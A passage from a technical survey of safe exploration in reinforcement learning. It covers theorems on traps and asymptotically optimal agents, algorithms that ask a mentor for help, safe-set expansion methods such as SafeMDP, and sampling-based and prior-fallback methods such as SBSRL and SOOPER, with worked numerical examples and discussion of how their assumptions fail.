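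Most theorems about learning avoid this problem by assumption. Kosoy describes two common ways to do this: assuming that the environment has no traps, or dividing time into episodes. Some episodic results assume a reset after each episode. Others measure regret in a way that ignores traps the agent has already entered. An agent can score well on that measure even after falling into every trap it meets, and algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into all of them.

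### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that the problem also arises outside contrived pairs of environments. The paper studies asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's expected future reward must eventually come arbitrarily close to the best any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this requirement, because no other policy would do better from there.

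Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where it is inaccessible. An event can be anything whose occurrence is determined by the agent's complete history, such as "the robot falls down the stairs". It is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it is inaccessible. They describe an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction as "incapacitated".

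The proof works by showing that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven towards the stairs five times and never does so again. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the real one except that a sixth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The robot would behave the same way there, never make the sixth attempt and miss that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to make the sixth attempt, and by the same reasoning the seventh, and so on for every plan in every recurring situation.

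If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending in a fatal fall, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Its chance of survival approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

The theorem needs one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that already earned that much would give up almost no reward by ignoring the imaginary sixth attempt, so the proof would fail. The three best-known agents of this kind don't need the assumption, because they try everything even when it is false. Another version of the theorem applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time, and covers events that the agent could cause from situations that make up a lasting share of its experience.

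### How well the premises hold up

Few people would deny that a robot outside a simulator can make irreversible mistakes, although the common assumption of ergodicity amounts to denying it.

The premise that the agent can't rule out a fatal result depends on what it knows at the start. The possibility that a sixth trip to the stairs will bring endless reward is far-fetched, and it matters in the proof only because asymptotic optimality has to hold in every computable environment, however improbable. An agent starts with fewer possibilities if somebody has told it about stairs, or if it can infer from one edge what will happen at another. Both kinds of knowledge come from outside the agent's own trials, the first as information and the second as an assumption about how alike different places are.

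The premise about learning the best behaviour is the easiest to give up. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them, as a boy, wondered if he could fly by leaping from somewhere high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he might have been missing out on a lifetime of flight. His choice was a mistake by the standard of asymptotic optimality, which is a reason to doubt that standard.

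An agent that maximises its expected reward under its own beliefs can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that amounts to choosing between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B may give 1 from some unknown step onwards, and gives nothing before then. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that B never gives a reward and 0.25 that it does so from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tries B at the start, because trying it once gives an average reward of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always pulling A. But if it pulls B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try would then give an average of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying B and never finds out if B starts giving rewards at step 500.

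An agent that is free to stop exploring is safe only if it has a safe alternative. In Kosoy's two environments it has none, because whichever action it takes first is risky. An expected-reward maximiser may also decide that a small risk of destruction is worth taking.

The word "incapacitated" can also make the theorem sound worse than it is. If the family puts a gate at the top of the stairs, the robot vacuum can no longer fall down them but cleans as well as before, so making the accident inaccessible is good engineering. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point when they compare exploration with childhood, where parents try to arrange their child's surroundings so that breaking an arm is possible but breaking a neck is not. They accept that "incapacitated" wouldn't suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before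 it could no longer destroy itself.

### Why low average regret is not safety

Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that the agent's average loss per step goes to zero. This is far too weak when harm is irreversible. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, while a careful human would have none. If the score for a step is the chance of getting through it safely, the agent's average regret is only 0.01. Its chance of getting through T = 10,000 steps safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To have a 99% chance of getting through them all, it would need a risk of about one in a million per step.

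A falling average risk doesn't ensure survival either, because the total risk can still grow. Suppose the risks of the first T steps add up to √T. Regret is then sublinear, and the average risk per step falls from 1% over 10,000 steps to 0.1% over a million. But the sum of the risks rises from 100 to 1,000, so the chance of survival shrinks further.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the scores instead of adding them. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is

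μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as runs get longer. Regret can shrink on longer runs because the agent knows the run's length in advance and can be more careful when the run is longer.

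The agent never observes μₜ. A real agent can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was, so in this model the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

### When a few questions are enough

To get by with few questions, the agent has to apply an answer to situations other than the one it asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then

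|μₜ(x, mentor's action in x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the mentor has shown the robot what to do at a spot two centimetres away. Copying that action adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case regret goes to 1, its highest possible value. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

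The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it picks the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong step has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but together they leave the agent with only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

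A mentor who follows 10,000 unrelated rules is an odd mentor. The positive result excludes such cases by requiring that the agent know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class be simple enough to learn when mistakes do no harm. There are two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. If the dimension is d, a learner that sees the right answer after every step can limit itself to d mistakes, whatever situations an opponent chooses for it.
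- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are spread out. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. "Spread out" means that an opponent can't concentrate the situations in a very small region.

Suppose a car has to learn the rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" without knowing c. The rule's VC dimension is 1, because no value of c makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep choosing distances from the narrowing range where c might still lie. The car can learn the rule safely if obstacles appear at reasonably varied distances.

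The algorithm keeps a list of policies with a weight for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, with the weights as odds, and looks at the action which that policy proposes.
2. If the mentor has never shown that action in a nearby situation, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. On some randomly chosen steps it asks in any case, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.

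The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for nearby answers limits how dangerous each one can be. The robot can fail this check even in a familiar place. If the mentor has always turned left on the square beside the drop and the chosen policy proposes going forward, the robot asks for help.

Without local generalisation, even a simple class of policies doesn't help. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible.

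### Being useful as well as safe

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and the situations in its model don't have to result from the agent's actions. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, a single attempt and few questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* answers this a year later, under similar conditions. Local generalisation now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar probabilities for the next state.

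Regret in this version compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor ends up in a good state and the agent in a trap, the agent's regret includes everything it loses there. The central step of the proof shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe in the 2024 sense also does well by this measure, because its regret is at most T + 1 times its total excess risk. The most an agent can lose in a catastrophe is the reward of the whole run. In a run of 10,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with a total excess risk of 1% loses at most about 100 in reward compared with the mentor.

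The environment can have infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. The paper describes its guarantee as the first of its kind, to its authors' knowledge. It acknowledges that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because computing the list of policies takes too long.

Kosoy had already obtained a guarantee for finite environments, with a method called delegative reinforcement learning. The agent can delegate any single decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action in the same state.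 Otherwise, it delegates. The actions it takes itself are safe because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. In the example with two opposite traps, one delegation is enough, since the advisor's choice reveals which environment the agent is in.

The advisor must also take an optimal action with at least some small probability in every state. An agent can therefore learn to do much better than an advisor who is safe but usually clumsy. The two guarantees by Plaut's group only ensure that the agent matches the mentor. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations only about tenfold. The bound is weaker when there are many hypotheses, because it includes a factor of N¹·⁵ for N hypotheses, which is a billion if N is a million.

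### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to provide a guarantee when the possible environments don't fit on a finite list. Mentee never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs or hands control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

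The condition "from the same position" seriously limits this guarantee, because Mentee could satisfy it inside a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

They tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. Others held traps, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

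Mentee was the only learning agent in this comparison with access to a mentor, and the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps. The experiment therefore shows the value of that knowledge, but not whether Mentee's elaborate rule for asking is better than a simple one, such as asking on the first few hundred steps.

A later design tries to protect the agent while it also pursues reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that returns control to a mentor whenever its uncertainty makes optimising look risky. The paper includes a proof that the agent's own optimising will not trigger any given event of low complexity, roughly one with a short description, before a mentor has. The agent's average regret compared with the best available mentor also goes to zero. Its beliefs cover too many possible environments for a real computer to handle, and computable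 approximations are left to future work.

### Head starts, demonstrations and advice

Practical methods for using a teacher are older than these theorems. Kosoy takes the delegation setting from 1997 work by Clouse, who called it "ask for help".

The simplest method is to give the agent initial knowledge, for example by setting its first estimates from a teacher's examples. This keeps it from wandering through irrelevant states. But García and Fernández point out that it doesn't prevent accidents later, when the agent explores to improve.

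Another method is to have the agent copy a policy from demonstrations. The copy is limited by the teacher's ability, and the agent has nothing to follow once it leaves the demonstrated path. García and Fernández stored 600,000 state-action pairs from 100 flights of their simulated helicopter by a safe controller, and had an agent copy the action from the most similar stored state. It crashed continually because each copied action was slightly wrong, and the errors added up until the helicopter was in states unlike any in the memory. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, driving demonstrations have a similar gap because they mostly show normal driving and seldom show how to recover from trouble.

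An agent can fill such gaps by asking for advice. PI-SRL, García and Fernández's method that uses a memory of familiar states, does this even while the agent is still learning to copy the controller. Whenever the helicopter reached an unfamiliar state, the controller chose the action and the agent stored it. With fewer than 50,000 state-action pairs in memory, the copy hovered almost as well as the controller.

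PI-SRL adds its random changes only after that. In the parking task, the agent made 500 attempts at each size of change. With no changes, it had no collisions but never improved. Small changes improved it slightly, still without collisions. Changes 100 times larger produced the highest total reward, 3,053, compared with about 2,400 that the original controller would have earned, but they also caused an average of 78.8 collisions, or about one in every six attempts. Even larger changes led to more collisions and less reward.

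García and Fernández advise starting with tiny changes and increasing them until the policy is good or the damage is high. Designers who follow this advice are also learning by trial and error, because they find the limit of safe changes by exceeding it. The method is completely safe only if they stop after the copying stage.

A teacher can also watch the agent and step in without being asked. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the teacher can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, because it leaves the agent alone the rest of the time. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it would never occur to them, and then fail to recognise it when the agent begins it. This arrangement therefore needs a mentor who can judge unfamiliar behaviour as well as act safely, while Mentee needs only one who acts safely. Abouelazm and colleagues note that teachers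 may also step in when they shouldn't, because people can't see what a learning car intends and may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have got it out of trouble.

In their own study of a learning car that turns to an expert program when uncertain, a budget limits the share of training steps with advice. The table gives the share of junctions that the trained car crossed successfully:

| Advice budget | Fairly dense traffic | Densest traffic |
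|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 25% of training steps | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With the largest budget, the car did worse than with no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the car relying too much on the expert, which was not available in the final tests. When they let the car end each period of advice early if it estimated that its own action was better, the 75% budget gave 0.72 in fairly dense traffic. The gain from the smallest budget is well within the variation between runs.

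These results come from testing the finished policies at three junctions that the car had not seen in training. The study doesn't report how many collisions happened during training, with or without advice, so it doesn't show whether asking for advice made training safer. The expert also knew the state of every vehicle in the simulation, unlike a human driving instructor.

### What asking costs

Questions take up somebody's time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the bound on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a run of a million steps, and ignoring the other factors in the bound, this gives:

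| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

The share goes to zero as runs get longer, as the theorem states, but with 100 dimensions this would take longer than a human lifetime, because the agent needs answers that cover the whole state space. The paper suggests that starting with a set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. An agent may also need fewer questions in practice than the bound allows.

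The agent also inherits the mentor's faults. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps on average has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for tasks at which no mentor is almost always safe. Kosoy's guarantee assumes a safer advisor, one who never enters a trap.

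The hardest part may be knowing when to ask. The guarantees by Plaut's group assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far its situation is from earlier ones. PI-SRL also depends on a distance threshold, and if its designers set the threshold too high, the agent treats dangerous states as familiar. The right measure of distance is not always obvious. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly at 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different, although they are almost the same size.

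A missing variable makes this worse. If the robot on the landing can't represent a wet floor, a wet square looks exactly like the dry one where its mentor showed it what to do. The distance between the two is zero, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help but can decline to act. The agent experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in practice means on inputs not too different from familiar ones. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, although the bound is useful only when the inputs have few dimensions. Plaut proves that no such guarantee is possible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no input on which it can safely start experimenting.

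## Exploring outwards from states known to be safe

An agent with no one to ask for help can still avoid accidents if it starts somewhere safe and can predict the safety of nearby states from what it has already measured. It keeps a safe set of the states or policies it has enough evidence to call safe, and acts only within that set. Its measurements there may give it enough evidence to add a neighbouring state to the set before visiting it.

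Methods of this kind share three assumptions:

- A known start: somebody gives the agent at least one state or policy that is certainly safe.
- Regularity: similar states and actions have similar results, within limits the agent knows.
- Calibrated bounds: the agent can compute intervals that contain the true values with a stated high probability.

The argument that trial and error cannot be safe depends on the premise that an agent cannot rule out that an untried action is fatal. With these assumptions, an agent can rule this out for some untried actions.

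### How SafeMDP expands its safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must be at least h. The agent can take a noisy measurement of this value in its current state.

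To predict the safety value elsewhere, the agent uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values of two states are correlated, and this correlation usually weakens with distance. Given some measurements, the process provides a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state. The agent takes μ ± √β × σ as the range of likely values, where a larger β makes it more cautious. It also assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance.

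It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the interval for every state, and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that state.
2. Find the states that must be above the threshold. A state passes if some state in the current safe set has a lower bound that is still at least h after subtracting L times the distance between the two.
3. Remove any new state that the agent cannot reach in one step from the current safe set, or from which it cannot get back through states that passed step 2.
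4. Among the remaining states, find those where a measurement could enlarge the set. These are the states whose upper bound, if it were the true value, would let at least one more state pass step 2.
5. Go to whichever of these has the widest interval, by the shortest safe path, and measure there.

The agent stops when step 4 finds no states, or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen tolerance ε.

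Step 3 replaces Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return, and it takes much less computation because the agent already knows where its actions lead. Unlike Hans and colleagues' method, SafeMDP doesn't need a backup policy.

### Four floorboards

Suppose a robot explores an attic along a row of four floorboards, some of which may be too weak to carry it. A board's safety value is the extra weight in kilograms that it could bear with the robot on it, and the threshold is zero. The robot knows that board 1 is safe and assumes that the safety values of neighbouring boards differ by at most 10 kg.

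Its Gaussian process starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 kg for every board. The correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and 0.66 between boards two apart, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 kg. With β = 4, the intervals extend two standard deviations each way. The robot reads 15 kg on board 1, then 13 on board 2 and 6 on board 3:

| Boards measured | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Safe set |
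|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 17 | 4 to 22 | −5 to 25 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | 13 to 17 | 11 to 15 | 3 to 15 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 13 to 17 | 11 to 14 | 4 to 8 | 1, 2, 3 |

After the first reading, board 2 must be able to bear at least 13 − 10 = 3 kg extra, so it joins the safe set. Board 3 does not join it yet, because 13 − 20 is negative. Another reading on board 1 could not show that board 3 is safe, because even board 1's upper bound of 17 is less than 20. A reading on board 2 might, because 22 − 10 is positive, so the robot goes there. The same calculation with the new reading shows that board 3 is safe.

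The expansion ends on board 3. The upper bound there is 8, and 8 − 10 is negative, so no reading within the interval could show that board 4 is safe.

If the robot could drop down to board 3 but not climb back up, step 3 would have excluded the board, however strong it was.

### What the theorem promises

Turchetta and colleagues prove that two results hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. First, every state the agent visits has a safety value of at least h. Second, after a finite number of measurements, the safe set contains every state that the agent could add by repeated expansion if it knew the safety values to within ε. Every state in that set is also one that the agent could add by repeated expansion if it knew the values exactly.

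In the second result, exploration is complete only relative to L. If board 4 can bear 5 kg extra, it is safe, but even an exact reading of 6 on board 3 would not rule out a value of −4 for board 4. The robot therefore never goes there, and its exploration still counts as complete under the theorem.

The probability δ covers the whole run, which makes the required intervals extremely wide. The theorem sets

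β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements, B limits how irregular the safety function can be, and γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about it. With t = 100 and δ = 5%, and even if γ were only 1, the intervals would extend more than 360 standard deviations each way. An agent using them would hardly move.

Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed β at 2 in their experiment. This puts the lower bound 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a normally distributed value falls below such a bound about 8% of the time. They describe this choice as aiming for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. They also used the Gaussian process's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, without L.

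SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using a real height map of Mars that covered 120 by 70 metres and was divided into one-metre squares. Trying to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees. One corner of the map had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. Without the condition that it must be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe climb. Random exploration also led to an unsafe action. A version that went to the safe place it was most uncertain about, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

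This was an early demonstration at one site. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good coverage, and a rover on an unfamiliar planet would need the kernel settings before its first move.

### Uncertain dynamics and short-range warnings

SafeMDP does not work for an aircraft with a damaged elevator, because the controller no longer knows exactly what its actions do. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms for such cases. They require only an interval for each uncertain quantity in the agent's dynamics and a sensor that detects nearby fatal states, not a global safety function that rates every state in advance.

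Before each action, the first algorithm, SHERPA, looks for a temporary backup, which is a short series of commands that would bring the system close to a state it has already visited. If SHERPA finds no backup, the agent does not take the action. The second, OptiSHERPA, uses safety metrics to handle more complex dynamics. Mannucci and colleagues tested SHERPA on a simplified quadrotor and OptiSHERPA on an aircraft's altitude control, both in simulation.

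The earlier paper *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) shows in detail how such metrics can work. The algorithm divides the state space into tiles and uses the intervals to find every tile each command might lead to. It then takes the first action of the command with the best score. The operative metric favours tiles that the agent has explored or that its sensor has cleared, and heavily penalises those near a warning. The proximity metric favours tiles close to states the agent has visited.

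The predictions soon become vague. In the quadrotor test, the acceleration could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.6 metres per second squared. After 2.5 seconds of constant acceleration, this uncertainty alone spreads the predicted position over 1.1 metres. The algorithm therefore looked only three to five steps ahead.

| | Quadrotor in a room | Aircraft keeping its altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed for success | 300 | 600 |
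| Success with the operative metric | 100% | 15.7% |
| Success with the proximity metric | 44% | 22% |
| Average steps before failure with random actions | 19 | 60 |

The quadrotor received a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall and usually had time to turn. The elevator changes the aircraft's altitude only indirectly, through pitch and angle of attack, and five steps covered only half a second. In a typical failure, the aircraft slowly lost height while all short-term predictions looked safe. Near the altitude limit, every available command looked unsafe, and the controller picked one at random.

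Staying near visited states was not always a good way to explore either. If the quadrotor happened to begin with a steady turn, the proximity metric kept it circling for the rest of the run. This was safe, but the quadrotor learned almost nothing about the room.

### Limiting the cost in every sampled model

Recent methods apply the same idea to policies. They start from a policy known to be safe and try others as the data rule out more of the ways those policies could do harm. Each policy's expected total cost per episode must stay within a limit d.

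Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the robust version of this limit, in which the cost must be acceptable under every plausible model of the dynamics. Finding the worst model is intractable here, so their algorithm, SBSRL, checks a finite number of sampled models instead:

1. Draw M complete models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process.
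2. At each episode, clip every sampled model so that it stays within the confidence bounds the data allow.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d − Δ in every sampled model. The margin Δ allows for the gap between the samples and the real dynamics.
4. Require the policy to pass through enough uncertain situations to be informative.
5. Run it, update the Gaussian process and repeat. When no safe policy is informative enough, drop the requirement in step 4 and return the best safe policy.

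Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 1 and three sampled models predict costs of 6, 7 and 12 for a fast route. The average is about 8.3, so a limit on the average would allow the route. SBSRL rejects it until the data bring the third model's prediction down to 9.

Many methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, but the bonus needs careful tuning. The requirement in step 4 has no effect if the policy with the highest return is already informative enough.

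If the assumptions hold, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost of at most d, with probability at least 1 − 2δ for all episodes together. The proof needs enough samples for at least one to be within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere:

M ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics can be from the initial model, and exp(−φ) is the probability that a random draw for one variable stays within ζ of the initial model everywhere. With B = 2, δ = 5% and a 5% chance of such a draw, two state variables require about 65,000 samples and four require about 1.4 billion. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments, which is too few for the theorem to apply.

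In simulation, this version stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. These main experiments sampled each transition separately, which is another departure from the theory. Sampling complete models, as the proof requires, gave similar returns and no violations.

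For larger problems, SBSRL replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks. This version stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. Another test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions on the car. In three training runs of 75 episodes, SBSRL then earned more reward than this initial policy while staying within the limit. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

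### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* instead uses the known safe policy, called the prior, as a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, normally follows the policy being learned. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode, the expected cost of taking that action and then following the prior, and a penalty for uncertainty about the model. If the total reaches the cost limit, SOOPER switches to the prior.

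Suppose the limit is 10 and a car has incurred a cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, accelerating towards a gap and then following the prior has an expected further cost of 3. If uncertainty adds 5, the total is 12 and the prior takes over. After more episodes, uncertainty might add only 1, which brings the total to 8, so the learning policy may accelerate.

The learning policy trains on episodes simulated with the learned model. An episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and its final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point on. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers if it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes it collect the data that will permit more actions later.

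The safety guarantee mentioned earlier applies to the expected cost of every episode. The paper also includes a proof that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, goes to zero. This limits poor performance during learning, whereas some earlier guarantees concern only the final policy. But the prior has to be very good, with an expected cost no higher than the best safe policy's from every state, including states that a cautious driver would never have entered.

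In simulation, SOOPER kept its measured average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks in the main comparison, although its priors had been trained on different dynamics. It did the same on a cart-pole task with camera images as input. Across five training runs on a real race car with three obstacles, it started from a prior trained in a simulator and ended with about twice the prior's reward, again within the limit. It also worked with a prior trained on about ten minutes of data from the real car.

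Another test compared the prior with a simpler safe policy that just brakes. Braking also kept the cost within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly because a stopped robot gets no closer to the goal.

SBSRL and SOOPER both limit an expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. Both also rely on resets between episodes.

### When the assumptions fail

A hazard may be narrower than the agent's assumptions allow. Suppose woodworm has weakened board 2 to −5 kg, while the boards on either side can bear 15 kg extra. After its first reading, the robot calculates that board 2 can bear at least 3 kg extra, steps on it and falls through. More data can make the robot's estimate worse. If it goes around by another row and measures 15 kg on both board 1 and board 3, the Gaussian process's lower bound for board 2 rises from 4 to 13 kg, although the robot has never measured that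 board.

The robot could allow for larger differences between boards, but with a limit of 20 kg instead of 10 it would never leave board 1. Readings from safe boards do not show how abruptly the floor changes elsewhere, so the robot cannot test its assumption without risk, and somebody who knows about attics has to set the limit.

As in the earlier wet-floor example, all the networks in an ensemble can make the same wrong prediction. SBSRL's proof assumes that at least one sampled model is close to the true environment, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for networks. If all five share an error, the agent can stay within the cost limit in every model but exceed it on the track. SOOPER has the same weakness, because its uncertainty penalty comes from disagreement within an ensemble. Agreement also reduces the incentive to explore, so both agents may fail to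 collect the data that would reveal the error. In one simulated task, larger ensembles kept SBSRL further below the cost limit, but adding networks helps only if some of them make different errors.

The environment may also change during learning. Suppose a leak reduces board 2 from 13 kg to 3 kg, and the robot measures it again. The Gaussian process treats the difference as sensor noise and combines the old and new readings into an interval of about 7 to 10, well above the true value. This interval does not overlap with the earlier one of 11 to 14, so their intersection in step 1 of SafeMDP is empty. An empty interval would be a useful alarm, but the algorithm has no step for responding to it. SafeMDP intersects the intervals to keep the safe set from shrinking, which makes sense only if the floor stays the same. The proofs for SBSRL and SOOPER also combine confidence bounds from all episodes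 and assume fixed dynamics.

The 2026 experiments did not test such a change. SOOPER stayed within its limits when random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command affected every action, but these were present from the start of learning on the task. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) deals more directly with a wrong model. Its controller checks the learned model against new measurements in real time and adjusts its control strategy accordingly. In tests on a simulated cart-pole and a real quadrotor, it preserved safety in cases where existing methods failed. Such a check still needs some warning before the accident, so it could help with a board that weakens gradually but not with one that snaps suddenly.

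Finally, the best safe behaviour may depend on states that the agent cannot safely reach from where it starts. If board 4 is too weak but the floor beyond it is sound, the robot in the attic will never explore the far side. Somebody could carry it across, but this would have to be a separate exploration in SafeMDP, because the theorem requires a safe path between any two starting states.

A safe policy can be unreachable in the same way. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or the right, but every route in between hits it. If the initial policy goes left, no series of small, safe changes leads to the route on the right. SBSRL may still switch to that route if all its sampled models predict an acceptable cost, but its theorem compares the final policy only with policies that small, safe changes can reach. SOOPER's theorem compares SOOPER's final policy with the best safe policy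 overall. This stronger result depends on the stronger assumption about the prior policy, which must be able to take over safely even when the car is partway along the unfamiliar route.

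## Predicting risk and replacing dangerous actions

SOOPER, the algorithm that falls back on a cautious policy, checks each action before the car takes it. Among other checks of this kind, the mildest only make risky actions less likely, while the strictest, which researchers call shields, prevent them entirely.

### Making risky actions less likely

Risk-directed exploration leaves the agent's objective unchanged and affects only which actions it tries. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, base their measure of risk on a number that the agent already computes as it learns. After each step, it compares its old estimate with what it has just seen:

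δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

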